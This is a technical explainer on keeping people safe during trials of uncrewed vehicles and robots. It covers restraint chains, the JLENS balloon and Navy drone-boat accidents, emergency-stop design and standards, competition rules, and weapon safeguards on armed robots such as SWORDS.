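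The tether was then lying across a steel cable above the site's power lines. Previous balloons had carried electricity through their tethers, and the cable was there to protect staff if one broke away. The cable scraped about 18 feet (5.5 metres) of the tether's jacket, and within seconds the tether snapped where they touched. It had been strong enough to pass its latest laboratory tests, but it failed when it rubbed against steel. After the accident, two samples from the truck's drum passed the strength tests again, and a third, from the crash site, broke at 98.3 per cent of the required load.

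The investigating officer mainly blamed the late decision to bring the balloon down, and found that the missing chocks contributed substantially. The same balloon had flown 65 times in the previous 90 days without trouble, but those flights were little evidence of whether the truck could hold it in winds that occur in Puerto Rico less than 0.01 per cent of the time.

### Reach, snags and recoil

A longer chain enlarges the danger area faster than it lengthens the vehicle's run. If the farthest corner of the vehicle is 4 metres from its towing eye, a 5-metre chain lets that corner reach 9 metres from the anchor, which gives a danger area of about 250 square metres. A 10-metre chain increases the reach to 14 metres and the area to more than 600 square metres. Chain stretch and any movement of the anchor increase both further.

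A chain's effective length can also shrink during a trial. If the vehicle drives over the chain, a wheel or track may catch it and wind the vehicle in towards the anchor. The chain can also shorten by wrapping around a post inside the circle. The vehicle then stops closer to the anchor than planned, and the chain may pull on an axle or a brake hose from a direction nobody has considered.

The direction of the pull matters because a chain can turn a vehicle over. If the 1,000 kg vehicle in the earlier example has wheels 1.2 metres apart, a steady pull from the side, low down, will make the tyres slide before the vehicle tips. The vehicle will tip first if the chain pulls from higher than half the wheel spacing divided by the friction coefficient, which here is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 metres. If a kerb or a rut holds the tyres, it can tip with the chain much lower. A high attachment at the back is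 also dangerous, because the vehicle can rear up when its wheels drive forward against the chain. The lowest sound attachment point is therefore usually the best.

When a line breaks, the energy stored in it can throw the broken end back. In a soldier's account published by the North Carolina National Guard, a driver tried to free a stuck recovery truck by driving another truck to the end of a chain and jerking it. After several tries the stuck truck was moving slightly, and the soldier advised stopping, but the driver tried once more. The chain snapped beside the towing hook and flew back towards the stuck truck's cab. The Army's recovery manual calls this kind of sudden strain "acceleration impact". A loose restraint chain is strained in the same way when it tightens.

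In the 1,000 kg example, the restraint stores up to about 4.5 kJ. If a tenth of that energy went into a broken shackle weighing 1 kg, the shackle would fly off at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. A stretchy nylon rope reduces the peak force but releases most of its stored energy if it breaks. An absorber that works by tearing stitching is much safer because it turns the energy into heat and damaged cloth.

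U.S. Army's *TM 9-2350-292-10*, a manual for an armoured recovery vehicle, tells everyone to keep at least twice the length of the cable away during winching, because it could snap. Applied to the 10-metre chain, that rule would put the crowd 20 metres away, although the vehicle itself can reach only 14. With the 5-metre chain the two distances are nearly equal, at 10 and 9 metres. A crowd line based only on the vehicle's reach may therefore be too close if the chain is long. (How testers set the full exclusion zone is the subject of a later section.)

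### Barriers

A vehicle can accelerate before it reaches a barrier. The highway dividers that the US Army Aberdeen Test Center suggests for cable-controlled vehicles must be substantial enough to keep the vehicle out of the operator's area, but the Center doesn't say how heavy they should be or what impact they should withstand. Testers have to work that out for each vehicle.

The usual measure is kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. The two-tonne prototype carries 7.7 kJ at 10 km/h and 123 kJ at 40 km/h. A 70-ton vehicle carries 245 kJ at 10 km/h. Makers of security barriers rate them by crashing a vehicle of known mass into them at a known speed. Under the American standard ASTM F2656, a barrier earns an M30 rating by stopping a 6,800 kg truck at 30 mph (48 km/h), an impact of about 610 kJ. The test result includes how far the truck got past the barrier, which affects the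 safety of anyone standing behind it.

Highway dividers mostly steer cars that hit them at a shallow angle back into their lane, whereas a runaway UGV may hit one head-on. Suppose the prototype hits a free-standing two-tonne divider at 10 km/h and the two move together. If the motor cuts out, friction stops them after about 40 cm. At 40 km/h, they slide more than 6 metres. If the motor keeps running, the prototype can push with up to 15.7 kN while the divider resists with only 9.8 kN, so it may not stop at all, even after a slow impact. Linking the dividers into a row or fixing them to the ground solves most of this problem, but the operator should still not stand directly behind them.

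A barrier can also be strong enough to hold a vehicle but too low to keep it from climbing over. Military vehicles are designed to climb walls and cross gaps, and the Center's standard obstacle tests measure how well they do this. Those tests come after the restrained ones, so the team choosing a barrier has to rely on the developer's figure for the highest step the vehicle can climb, and add a margin.

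### The balloon that broke its tether

On 28 October 2015 an Army radar balloon broke loose from Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, the home of the test centre that wrote the UGV procedures. The balloon was part of JLENS, a system meant to detect cruise missiles approaching Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Missing batteries among issues that caused Army's runaway blimp in 2015* (2016), it weighed 7,000 pounds (3.2 tonnes) and flew on a tether 1⅛ inches (29 mm) thick. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, gives the weight of the mooring station and tether system as 180,000 pounds (82 tonnes). The tether broke even though the anchor was about 25 times as heavy as the balloon.

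A pressure sensor called a pitot tube failed first, and the ground crew did not detect or fix the fault. Fans inside the balloon should have raised its internal pressure as the wind rose, but without a correct reading they did not start. According to a military spokesman in The Hill's *Military blames mechanical failure for runaway blimp*, a tail fin then sagged, and a lightning-rod cable wrapped around it and tore it. The balloon became unstable and swung broadside to gusts of up to 69 mph (111 km/h), and the added drag pulled the tether apart.

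The crew had some warning before the tether broke. The U.S. Army's *Limited Use Safety Accident Investigation Report* (2017) states that the control system had already logged tail failures, the tension in the tether and a requirement to remake the tether's end. The Los Angeles Times reported that the whole chain of events took 13 hours. Defense News' *After blimp's wild ride, JLENS program will fly again, NORAD says* (2016) reports that investigators attributed the accident to a combination of design, human error and procedure, rather than to any single mistake or design flaw.

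The JLENS balloon is an imperfect guide to chaining a ground vehicle, because friction limits how hard wheels can pull and nothing similar limits the force of the wind. But in both cases a fault in the machine can increase the load on its restraint. Engineers who size a tether for a balloon that is working properly, or a chain for a vehicle that starts gently, have not allowed for the conditions in which the restraint is most needed.

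The Army also had an automatic device that should have deflated the balloon and brought it down within two miles, but nobody had installed its backup batteries. The balloon came down about four hours later and 160 miles (257 km) away, according to AIN's *U.S. Army Aerostat Escapes Mooring Station, Causes Havoc* (2015). On the way, its trailing tether damaged power lines and cut off electricity to 35,000 people. An earlier balloon, which broke away in Texas in 2002, drifted more than 300 miles and also damaged power lines with the remains of its tether, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aerostat accident report released* (2002). A chained UGV that breaks loose could likewise drag several metres of chain, and perhaps a stake, behind it.

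The military at first planned to fly JLENS again. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* records that in July 2017 officials directed the programme to prepare for termination.

### The boat on the other end of the line

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed Navy vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. According to a Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the vessel had received an "inadvertent command", accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the boat's captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy stopped the activity for a safety review and added new procedures.

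It is unclear where the command came from. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes it to a human participant, which goes further than the Navy's statement. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by Dawn, gives a plausible explanation but cites only one source, an unnamed person with direct knowledge. That person blamed a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the vessel's own systems and autonomous software from another supplier.

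Reuters identified the vessel as one made by BlackSea, whose Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) is 16 feet (4.9 metres) long and can reach 22 knots (41 km/h). The Navy would not confirm the model. It also did not say whether the towline pulled the support boat over or the vessel struck it. A towline can capsize a boat if the towed vessel overtakes it and veers off, because the line then pulls the boat sideways and the boat lacks the grip that tyres give a road vehicle. Even if the hulls collided, the towline had kept a crewed boat within a few metres of a machine that could move without warning.

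On land, the same thing could happen to a driver who tows a UGV to its test site or sits in a truck that serves as its anchor. The restraint limits the UGV's movement relative to the truck but does not protect the person inside the truck, so nobody should be in an anchor or leaning on it.

A second accident followed weeks later, with no line involved. One uncrewed boat stalled during a Navy test off California, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters identified the boats as made by Saronic and BlackSea. Holding the stalled boat in place would not have prevented the collision, because the danger came from the other boat. The Navy has kept using such craft, and a GARC took part in a live-fire exercise off Hawaii in July 2026, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training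 exercise* (2026).

Disabling the propulsion is a simpler way to prevent the towing accident than using a better line. A vessel or vehicle under tow rarely needs to move under its own power, so the crew can disconnect the starter or the drive battery before attaching the line and reconnect it only after everyone has moved away.

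## Building an emergency stop that works when the vehicle does not

A chain stops a vehicle only where the slack runs out, whereas an emergency stop (E-stop) lets a person halt it anywhere within range. The E-stop must work whatever the vehicle's normal controls are doing, which is difficult because the fault that prompts someone to press it is often in those controls.

### From the button to the brake

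A radio-operated stop typically works like this:

1. An observer presses a button on a hand-held transmitter, and the transmitter stops sending its "run" signal.
2. A receiver on the vehicle detects that the signal has ended and cuts the current to a relay, a switch that an electromagnet holds closed.
3. A spring opens the relay. This cuts the power to the throttle or drive motors, and to another electromagnet that has been holding the brake off.
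4. A stronger spring applies the brake, which stays on until somebody restores the power.

Every step takes away a signal or a current, so a flat transmitter battery or a broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button. Engineers call a device fail-safe if a fault or loss of power brings it to its safe state, but no design is fail-safe against every fault. For example, if the relay's contacts have welded together, they stay closed even when its coil loses current. Designers therefore often put two relays in series, so that either can cut the power, and add a circuit that prevents a restart if one has stuck. Electrical safeguards like these cannot compensate for worn brake linings.

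Overbot, an entry in DARPA's Grand Challenge races for driverless vehicles, had a chain of this kind. Before the driving computer could take over, somebody had to release all three emergency-stop buttons and enable the radio stop, which closed one relay. The computer then closed a second. Current reached the throttle's electromagnet and the relay that enabled the ignition only after both relays had closed, so the computer could not start the vehicle on its own.

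What the relay should cut depends on how the vehicle is powered. Switching off the ignition stops a petrol engine, but some diesels keep running without electricity unless a valve shuts off their fuel. On an electric vehicle, cutting the motor's power usually also removes regenerative braking, in which the motor slows the vehicle by acting as a generator. The mechanical brake must then stop the vehicle alone.

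Team Caltech's *Technical Paper* (2003) describes an early solution to the braking problem. The team's Grand Challenge vehicle was a Chevrolet Tahoe of about 2.7 tonnes, in which an electric actuator pulled the brake pedal. In what the team called a hard stop, a special circuit cut power to the throttle and brake actuators. The throttle then closed, but the brake actuator stayed where it was. The team therefore added a gas spring, a sealed cylinder of compressed gas that pushes out a rod. A solenoid held the spring back while it had power. When the power was cut, the solenoid released the spring, which pushed the brake pedal to the floor and held it there.

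The gas spring needed no electricity but still relied on the car's ordinary hydraulic brakes, so a brake fluid leak could have made both the actuator and the spring ineffective. Many heavy lorries avoid this problem with springs that apply the brakes at the wheels unless air pressure holds them off, so an air leak puts the brakes on. The Caltech paper describes the stop's design, but the team had not yet tested it extensively.

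### What the Army means by independent

The Army's 2008 procedure calls for an independent emergency stop as a backup to the one in the vehicle's own control system. The US Army Aberdeen Test Center sets these main requirements:

- The stop must be separate from the on-board computers and from the operator's workstation.
- It must have its own power supply.
- An independent observer must be able to use it, whether in the command vehicle, in a chase vehicle or somewhere else.
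- A fail-safe mechanical device must apply the brakes.

A separate power supply is useful even for a fail-safe stop, which halts the vehicle when the stop itself loses power. A receiver that shares the vehicle's battery can lose power for an instant whenever the motors draw a heavy current, stopping the vehicle unnecessarily. A voltage spike from the drive system could also damage the receiver and leave its relay closed. If the brake needs electricity to engage, which the Army's last requirement is meant to prevent, the stop cannot work at all without its own supply.

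An emergency stop that looks separate from the driving controls on a diagram may still share an antenna, a connector or a radio band with them. If they share a band, one source of interference can block both. Using a separate frequency takes planning, because the Army wants details of every transmitter and receiver at least 120 days before a test.

The observer is there because the person driving is busy and may see only what the vehicle's camera shows. When DARPA first ran its RACER off-road vehicles with nobody aboard, in March 2023, a safety operator watched from a chase vehicle, according to DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023). Following the UGV helps keep the observer within radio range, but the chase vehicle must not follow too closely. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second and the UGV brakes suddenly, a driver behind it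 who takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard will end up 10 metres closer to it.

Team Caltech's emergency stop came closer to the Army's later requirements for the brake than to those for independence. A single circuit handled the radio stop, the buttons on the vehicle and an automatic check that the computers were still running, so a fault in that circuit could have disabled all three.

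### Stopping on silence or on a signal

With the stop in the numbered list, the transmitter sends a heartbeat, a signal at regular intervals, and the receiver halts the vehicle if the heartbeat is absent for too long. Another kind of receiver acts only when a stop message arrives, so it does nothing if a fault blocks that message. An observer pressing the button on a healthy system might not notice the difference.

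| Fault | If the stop acts on loss of signal | If the stop acts on arrival of a signal |
|---|---|---|
| The transmitter's battery is flat | The vehicle stops | The button has no effect |
| Interference blocks the radio | The vehicle stops | The button has no effect until the interference ends |
| The receiver loses power | The vehicle stops | The button has no effect |
| The vehicle drives out of range | The vehicle stops, perhaps in a bad place | The vehicle carries on and nobody can stop it by radio |
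| The relay's contacts weld together | The button has no effect | The button has no effect |

An emergency stop that activates only when it receives a signal can be broken for weeks without anybody noticing. Testing it before every run helps, but the receiver may still fail during the run.

The designer of a heartbeat system has to decide how long a silence to tolerate. Suppose the transmitter sends ten messages a second and the receiver triggers a stop after five consecutive misses. The vehicle then keeps driving for about half a second after the signal fails, which is 5 metres at 10 metres per second. Triggering after two misses would cut this to about 2 metres but would cause more false stops. If one message in ten is lost at random, a run of five misses occurs about once every three hours, while a run of two occurs about five times a minute. Real losses tend to cluster, for example when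 the vehicle passes behind a hill, so long runs would be more common than estimated here.

False stops waste time, and a tired crew may be tempted to prevent them by lengthening the signal timeout or bypassing the receiver. A better antenna or a closer observer is usually safer. The trade-off may differ on a battlefield, because an enemy with a jammer could halt any vehicle that stops when it loses the signal.

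A heartbeat may also continue after the button's wiring has failed if the software that generates it does not check the button. Radio equipment that stores and repeats old messages could also keep a vehicle running, so designers number the messages and have the receiver reject repeats. The automatic check in the Caltech vehicle, known as a watchdog, applied the heartbeat principle on board by cutting power to the actuators if the computers stopped working. A watchdog detects a frozen computer, but not one that is still running and steering the vehicle towards a crowd.

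### How far the vehicle travels before it stops

The stopping distance is v(t₁ + t₂) + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t₁ the observer's reaction time, t₂ the delay in the system and a the braking deceleration. The system delay includes the radio and relay delays and the time the brakes take to engage.

A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) with a system delay of 0.8 seconds covers 8 metres before it starts to slow down. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 12.5 metres, for a total of 20.5 metres. If the observer takes one second to react, the total rises to 30.5 metres. The table shows results for other speeds with the same delays and braking.

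| Speed | Reaction (1 s) | System delay (0.8 s) | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) | 2.8 m | 2.2 m | 1.0 m | 6.0 m |
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 4 m | 3.1 m | 12.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 8 m | 12.5 m | 30.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 16 m | 50 m | 86 m |

At low speed, most of the stopping distance comes from the delays before braking, so a faster radio or a more alert observer shortens it more than stronger brakes would. At 20 metres per second, braking accounts for more than half of the distance.

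These figures assume that the vehicle holds a steady speed until the brakes act, but a runaway may be gaining speed. If it is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared when it passes 10 metres per second, it will reach 13.6 metres per second before the brakes act and travel about 44 metres in total before stopping, compared with 30.5 metres at a steady speed. A downhill slope of 10 degrees reduces the braking from 4 to 2.3 metres per second squared, which lengthens the 30.5 metres to about 40 even if the speed stays steady during the delays. To calculate a safe distance, testers should therefore use the longest delay and the weakest braking they have reason to expect.

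### DARPA's recovery receiver

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, in which robots explored tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves, used an emergency stop that activated when it received a signal. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) describes a 9-gram radio receiver that teams had to fit to every mobile robot weighing more than half a kilogram. In normal operation, the receiver held one output pin at a low voltage. A stop signal switched the pin to a high voltage and latched it there, and the robot then had 30 seconds to halt.

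The stop was meant to let DARPA's staff enter the course safely and collect the robots after a run. Underground robots often lose radio contact, and the contest partly tested how well they coped, so a stop triggered by lost contact might have halted them at the first bend. The staff carried the transmitter with them, so the signal was likely to be strong near the people it protected. They could send the signal and wait before approaching, so a delay of 30 seconds did not matter much. Each team had its own encryption key to prevent stray stop signals from halting its robots during a scored run.

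This receiver would have been inadequate as the only protection. Its pin stayed low if the receiver was dead or out of range, just as it did in normal operation. The receiver also drew its power from the robot and relied on the robot's electronics to read the pin and act on it. If the robot's computer had crashed with the motors running, the pin could have changed correctly while the robot drove on. A team could avoid this by connecting the pin to a hardware cut-off, but DARPA accepted any method that stopped the robot in time.

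The latch also had a weakness, because restarting the receiver returned the pin to low, and switching the robot off and on restarted the receiver. A robot whose voltage dipped after a stop could therefore have come back on with no record of the stop order. The receiver was also a transponder for tracking the robots, so the staff had some evidence that it had been working when a robot last passed a tracking point.

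DARPA's *SubT Challenge Finals Rules* also required each team to have its own wireless stop, able to halt a robot within 30 seconds and all the team's robots in radio range within 60. Robots over 10 kg also had to carry a red button that stopped them within five seconds. The button worked without the radio, but someone had to get close enough to press it.

DARPA (2026) kept the same arrangement in the rules for the final of its Triage Challenge, in which robots search for people playing casualties. Ground robots may travel at up to 5 metres per second but must stay at least 2 metres from a casualty. With the delays and braking in the table above, an observer would need 12 metres to stop a robot travelling at 5 metres per second. Even at 1 metre per second, the robot would travel 1.9 metres before stopping. If a robot swerved towards a casualty at close range, the emergency stop would probably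 act too late, so keeping the 2-metre gap depends mainly on how the robot drives.

### Who holds the button

The European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) tests uncrewed vehicles on tasks such as reconnaissance and convoy driving. The Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition (IGVC) is an American contest for autonomous vehicles that students build. The table compares the emergency stops required by the rules for their 2026 events, using ELROB's draft *Concept & Rules* (2025) and IGVC's *Official Competition Details, Rules and Format* (2025).

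| | ELROB 2026 | IGVC 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the wireless stop | A team member who accompanies the vehicle | A judge |
| Required effect | An immediate stop, with brakes that hold on a slope | A quick and complete stop |
| Means | A latched stop with rugged electrical connections | Hardware, with no control through software |
| Button on the vehicle | Within reach from anywhere around it, and usable at walking pace | At the centre rear, 2 to 4 feet (0.6 to 1.2 m) above the ground |
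| Penalty for use | Every activation counts against the team | 10 feet off the distance if the team stops the vehicle, nothing if a judge does |

The IGVC's ban on software is the stronger rule on independence. It would exclude a vehicle that relies on its driving computer to detect the state of a pin and apply the brakes. But ELROB's rules are clearer about slopes. The IGVC course may include ramps with gradients of up to 15 per cent. On the steepest, a vehicle that lost drive power and had no brake could, within two seconds, be rolling back faster than the contest's limit of 5 mph (8 km/h). A judge could reasonably say that it had not come to a "complete stop", but requiring a holding brake would be better.

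The IGVC's wireless stop must work at a range of at least 100 feet (30 metres). The main course occupies an area of 120 by 100 feet, which is 156 feet from corner to corner, so a judge standing in one corner might not be able to stop a vehicle in the opposite one. A judge near the middle would be in range of the whole area.

Neither contest's stop rules specify what the vehicle should do if the emergency stop loses its radio link. An emergency stop that acts only when it receives a signal could therefore satisfy both sets of rules. ELROB warns that its organisers will stop an unresponsive vehicle even if they have to damage it, but they would first have to reach the vehicle.

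A team that loses points for pressing the stop button may hesitate for a second in the hope that its vehicle will recover, and at 10 metres per second the vehicle travels another 10 metres in that time. Giving the button to a judge removes this temptation. An ELROB official can order the team's assistant to press it, but the assistant needs time to hear and understand the order.

### Latching and restarting

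An emergency stop should latch, meaning it stays in force after the person lets go of the button. The buttons on DARPA's robots stay down until somebody twists them. The International Electrotechnical Commission has issued a new edition of IEC 60947-5-5, its standard for latching emergency-stop devices, with a revised method of testing the latch (IEC, 2026).

Releasing the button should permit a restart but not cause one, because the person who released it is still beside the vehicle. ELROB requires an official's agreement before a stopped vehicle resumes, and its warning light must be on for five seconds before the vehicle moves. But the light stays on whenever the vehicle is switched on, so it may flash throughout a stop and give no new warning when the vehicle is about to move. An audible alarm that sounds as the vehicle begins to move is better for this purpose, and the US Army Aberdeen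 Test Center recommends one.

In the Triage Challenge, a team's safety officer may stop a robot, but only the supervisor at the base station may reset it. This keeps bystanders from restarting the robot. However, the supervisor may be in a separate tent, unable to see who is near the robot, so the crew still needs a clear report from somebody who can.

### Stop categories and reliability levels

Builders of industrial machinery have standard terms for these choices. The main one for electrical equipment is IEC 60204-1, whose current version is the 2016 edition with an amendment of 2021, according to a catalogue entry from IEC (2026). It divides stops into three categories:

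- **Category 0:** cut the power to the machine's actuators immediately.
- **Category 1:** bring the machine to a controlled stop under power, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The Caltech hard stop was close to category 0, although the steering kept its power. The team also had a soft stop, in which the computers released the throttle, braked fully and waited with the actuators locked. This is a category 2 stop, which is useful for a pause but depends on the computers.

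Category 1 suits a heavy vehicle that might skid or tip under sudden braking, but the controlled braking may never happen if the controls have failed. A timer separate from the computers should therefore cut the power whether or not the vehicle has braked. The vehicle in the stopping-distance example needs 2.5 seconds to brake from 10 metres per second, so its timer might be set to three seconds.

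IEC 62745, on cableless control, gives further guidance on wireless stops. A 2025 amendment to the European version of IEC 60204-1 refers designers to it (iTeh Standards, *EN 60204-1:2018/A1:2025*).

A stop category describes how a machine stops. To rate how likely the stop is to work, engineers use ISO 13849-1, whose 2023 edition grades safety functions in performance levels from a, the lowest, to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For level d, the range is from one in ten million to one in a million. At one in a million, a stop has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing dangerously during 1,000 hours of trials.

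Engineers estimate the failure rate of an emergency stop from the reliability of its components, the layout of its circuit and the share of faults that its self-checks catch. They cannot establish the rate by repeatedly pressing the button on one prototype, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is below one in a million per hour would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years.

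They also have to allow for faults with a shared cause. Suppose each of the two relays in series has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stuck. If the faults are unrelated, both will be stuck one time in a million. But if 5 per cent of the faults come from something that affects both relays, such as water in their box, the chance is about 50 in a million. The level also applies to the whole function, from button to brake, so a system with an excellent receiver but a poor relay does not get a high level. These methods come from factories, and relays shaken by a prototype crossing a muddy field may be less reliable than the component data suggest. The Army's 2008 procedure requires testers to determine the reliability of every emergency system but sets no numerical target.

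### When stopping is dangerous

A safe state is a condition in which the vehicle poses an acceptable risk in its current surroundings. For a UGV on flat, empty ground, that usually means standing still with the brakes on. On a 20-degree slope, the brakes of a two-tonne vehicle have to resist a downhill pull of about 6.7 kilonewtons, and on wet grass the vehicle may slide even with its wheels locked.

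Cutting all power can also make a moving vehicle harder to control. Team Caltech kept the steering powered during a hard stop because an unpowered steering actuator could move freely, and the team feared that the vehicle might flip if its wheels were not straight at high speed. But this meant a steering fault would continue after somebody pressed the button. Whether that is acceptable depends on speed, and there is much less reason to keep the steering powered on a vehicle limited to walking pace.

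A legged robot may need power just to stand. In June, DARPA (2026) added guidance that its recovery stop should halt a ground robot's movement without switching the robot off. The August rules keep this guidance and add that robots which need power to stand should not fall when the stop acts. Keeping the robot upright protects people nearby, since it may weigh as much as 200 kg, but its balancing software must keep running, so the stop cannot be fully independent of the robot's computers. If there is room, the robot can instead kneel or sit and then cut its own power, which would be a category 1 stop.

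At the 2013 DARPA Robotics Challenge trials, NASA's humanoid Valkyrie ran on a battery and carried a wireless emergency stop on its back, whereas the other robots had a stop in the cable to their operators, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *DRC SafeStop Case Study*, a promotional article. Valkyrie's stop turned the robot off, which would prevent a wrong arm movement, but a robot 1.9 metres tall will generally collapse without power unless something holds it up.

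Boats have no brakes, so a boat whose engine is stopped coasts and then drifts with the wind and current, with little or no steering. A current of 1 metre per second carries it 600 metres in ten minutes. It is also an obstacle, as the Navy found in 2025 when one uncrewed boat ran into another that had stalled. In open water with nobody close, cutting the engine may still be the best choice. In a harbour, it may be safer to hold position under power or steer slowly away from other vessels, if the controls still work.

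Cutting the power to a small multi-rotor aircraft makes it fall. From 30 metres, the greatest height the Triage Challenge allows, it would hit the ground at up to 24 metres per second (87 km/h). DARPA therefore has aircraft hover or return to their launch point when the team triggers its wireless stop, and makes the separate recovery stop optional for them. Inside a building, an aircraft returning to its launch point is likely to hit something on the way. DARPA advises teams to program small aircraft that enter buildings to land on the spot if contact is lost. An aircraft that has landed on the course may not take off again during that run.

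## Weapons on a restrained vehicle

An armed vehicle can kill people even when it is stationary. Chains and stands hold only the chassis, so the turret can still turn, and a bullet can pass over or through a fence that would stop the vehicle. Testers therefore need separate measures for the weapon.

A chain limits how far the vehicle can move, but the danger from a gun depends much more on where the barrel points. If the vehicle shifts a metre sideways and the barrel's direction stays the same, the bullets land a metre to one side. If the barrel turns by an angle θ, they miss by R tan θ, where R is the distance to the target.

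| Error in angle | Miss at 100 m | Miss at 500 m | Miss at 1,000 m | Miss at 2,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.7 m | 9 m | 17 m | 35 m |
| 3° | 5 m | 26 m | 52 m | 105 m |
| 5° | 9 m | 44 m | 87 m | 175 m |
| 30° | 58 m | 289 m | 577 m | 1,155 m |

Upward errors can be worse, because they may send a bullet over whatever is meant to catch it. Suppose an earth bank 3 metres high stands 50 metres from a gun whose muzzle is 1 metre above the ground. The top of the bank is 2 metres higher than the muzzle, so a bullet will clear it if a level barrel tilts up by more than 2.3 degrees (tan⁻¹(2/50)). If the two-tonne prototype has axles 2.5 metres apart, rolling its front wheels onto an 11 cm kerb tilts the gun far enough, even if the turret doesn't move. A light machine gun such as the American M249 can fire a bullet about 3.6 km.

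### Ammunition, power and stops

The surest measure is to leave out the ammunition, which eliminates the hazard instead of controlling it. Most restrained tests do not need live fire. Testers can watch whether the turret moves as commanded, and they can replace the solenoid that pulls the trigger with a lamp that lights when a command to fire gets through. Whoever unloads the gun has to remove the belt and also check the chamber, because a round may remain there.

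A crew can test the feed mechanism with inert rounds, which have the shape and weight of live ones but no primer or propellant. A practice shell has no explosive filling, but it does have propellant, so it leaves the barrel at full speed and can kill anyone it hits. Blanks have no bullet, but their hot gas and debris can injure someone close to the muzzle.

Isolating the weapon's power means physically disconnecting the circuit, usually with a removable plug or a key switch. The firing solenoid and the turret motors should have separate disconnects, so that testers can run the turret while the firing circuit is dead. Anyone working on the gun should keep the plugs in a pocket. The vehicle's emergency stop should also cut both circuits, but it is not a substitute for removing the plugs because another person can reset it.

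A loaded gun may fire even with the power off if the gun itself is faulty. In the M249 and many other machine guns, which fire from an open bolt, a catch called the sear holds the bolt back against a spring. If a worn sear slips, the bolt flies forward and fires a round. A worn sear can also keep the gun firing after the solenoid has released the trigger. On a crewed vehicle, a soldier behind the gun could stop it by twisting or breaking the ammunition belt.

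Mechanical stops are blocks that limit the turret's traverse (its sideways rotation) and the gun's elevation. Software can set the same limits, but it relies on an angle sensor and a working computer. A steel stop works without either if it is strong enough. A small turret with a moment of inertia of 20 kg m², turning at 60 degrees per second, has only about 11 joules of kinetic energy. But if it hits a stop half a metre from its axis and the stop gives by 2 mm, the peak force is about 11 kN, more than the weight of a one-tonne car. The force is higher if the motor is still driving the turret.

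The stop that limits the turret's swing must act directly between the turret and its base. A stop on the motor's side of the gearbox cannot hold the turret if a gear breaks.

Turret stops limit the gun's angle only relative to the vehicle. A vehicle on a single chain can drive around its anchor and face the crowd while the gun is still within its permitted arc. Before anyone loads the gun, testers therefore have to fix the vehicle's heading as well as its position, for example with chains at both ends or blocks on either side of the tracks.

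A firing circuit should need two independent actions, normally one to arm the weapon and one to fire it. The simplest version has two switches in series, so that a single stuck switch cannot complete the circuit. The actions are not independent if both are buttons on the same screen, because one software fault could send both commands over the same radio link. It is safer to arm the gun with a key at the vehicle, or through a separate receiver with its own relay. The arming should also lapse after a set time, or an operator who forgets to disarm the weapon will leave it one button-press from firing.

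### Drawing the danger area

Even with these measures, live firing needs a danger area that people stay out of. Its length is the greatest distance the projectile can travel, not the distance to the target. Its width covers the arc through which the gun can turn, plus a margin on each side for scatter and ricochets. A bullet that hits stony ground or water at a shallow angle may ricochet to one side and still be moving fast enough to kill.

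The area of a wedge is πR² × angle/360. The table uses the M249's range of 3.6 km for R and assumes a margin of 10 degrees on each side. Real danger areas are not exact wedges, and the margin may need to be wider on hard ground.

| How far the gun can turn | Total angle of the wedge | Danger area |
|---|---|---|
| Clamped on one bearing | 20° | 2.3 km² |
| Stops at 30° to either side | 80° | 9 km² |
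| No stops | 360° | 41 km² |

Without stops, the danger area also includes the operators' position. They must work from a bulletproof shelter or control the vehicle from more than 3.6 km away, which is probably beyond the range of a small robot's radio. Good stops and a fixed heading let them stand a short distance behind the gun.

Those distances depend on the stops and clamps holding. If one breaks, people outside the wedge may be in the line of fire.

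### The SWORDS robots

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a machine gun. Foster-Miller, a Massachusetts company, developed it with the Army's armaments centre at Picatinny Arsenal by adding a weapon mount to the Talon, a bomb-disposal robot. *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006) gave its weight as about 200 pounds (90 kg) and its operating range as 400 to 800 metres with a clear line of sight. The mount could turn 30 degrees to either side and tilt the gun 30 degrees up or 15 down. Those limits suited combat better than a test range, because a gun raised 30 degrees would fire far over any ordinary earth bank.

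The Army's centre had asked for several safety changes. Foster-Miller disabled firing on the move, because the mount had no stabilisation to keep the gun on target over bumps. The operator now had to follow a set sequence to arm and fire the weapon, and could tell when communications were degraded. A kill switch could power the robot down at greater distances than it was meant to fight at. In tests, the operator sometimes lost the video picture because of radio interference, but Dean and Zecca reported no safety problems from it.

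The Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq in the summer of 2007. The following year Kevin Fahey, the Army's program executive officer for ground combat systems, told a robotics conference that the turret had moved without a command and that "everybody lost confidence in it", according to Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. Fahey said that the gun had never fired by itself. He blamed hurried development that had skipped thorough engineering, and warned that one serious accident could delay armed robots by 10 to 20 years.

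Press coverage soon exaggerated the incident. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* jokingly described the movement as a rebellion and said the robots had apparently tried to aim at American soldiers. It quoted Fahey as saying only that the gun "started moving when it was not intended to move".

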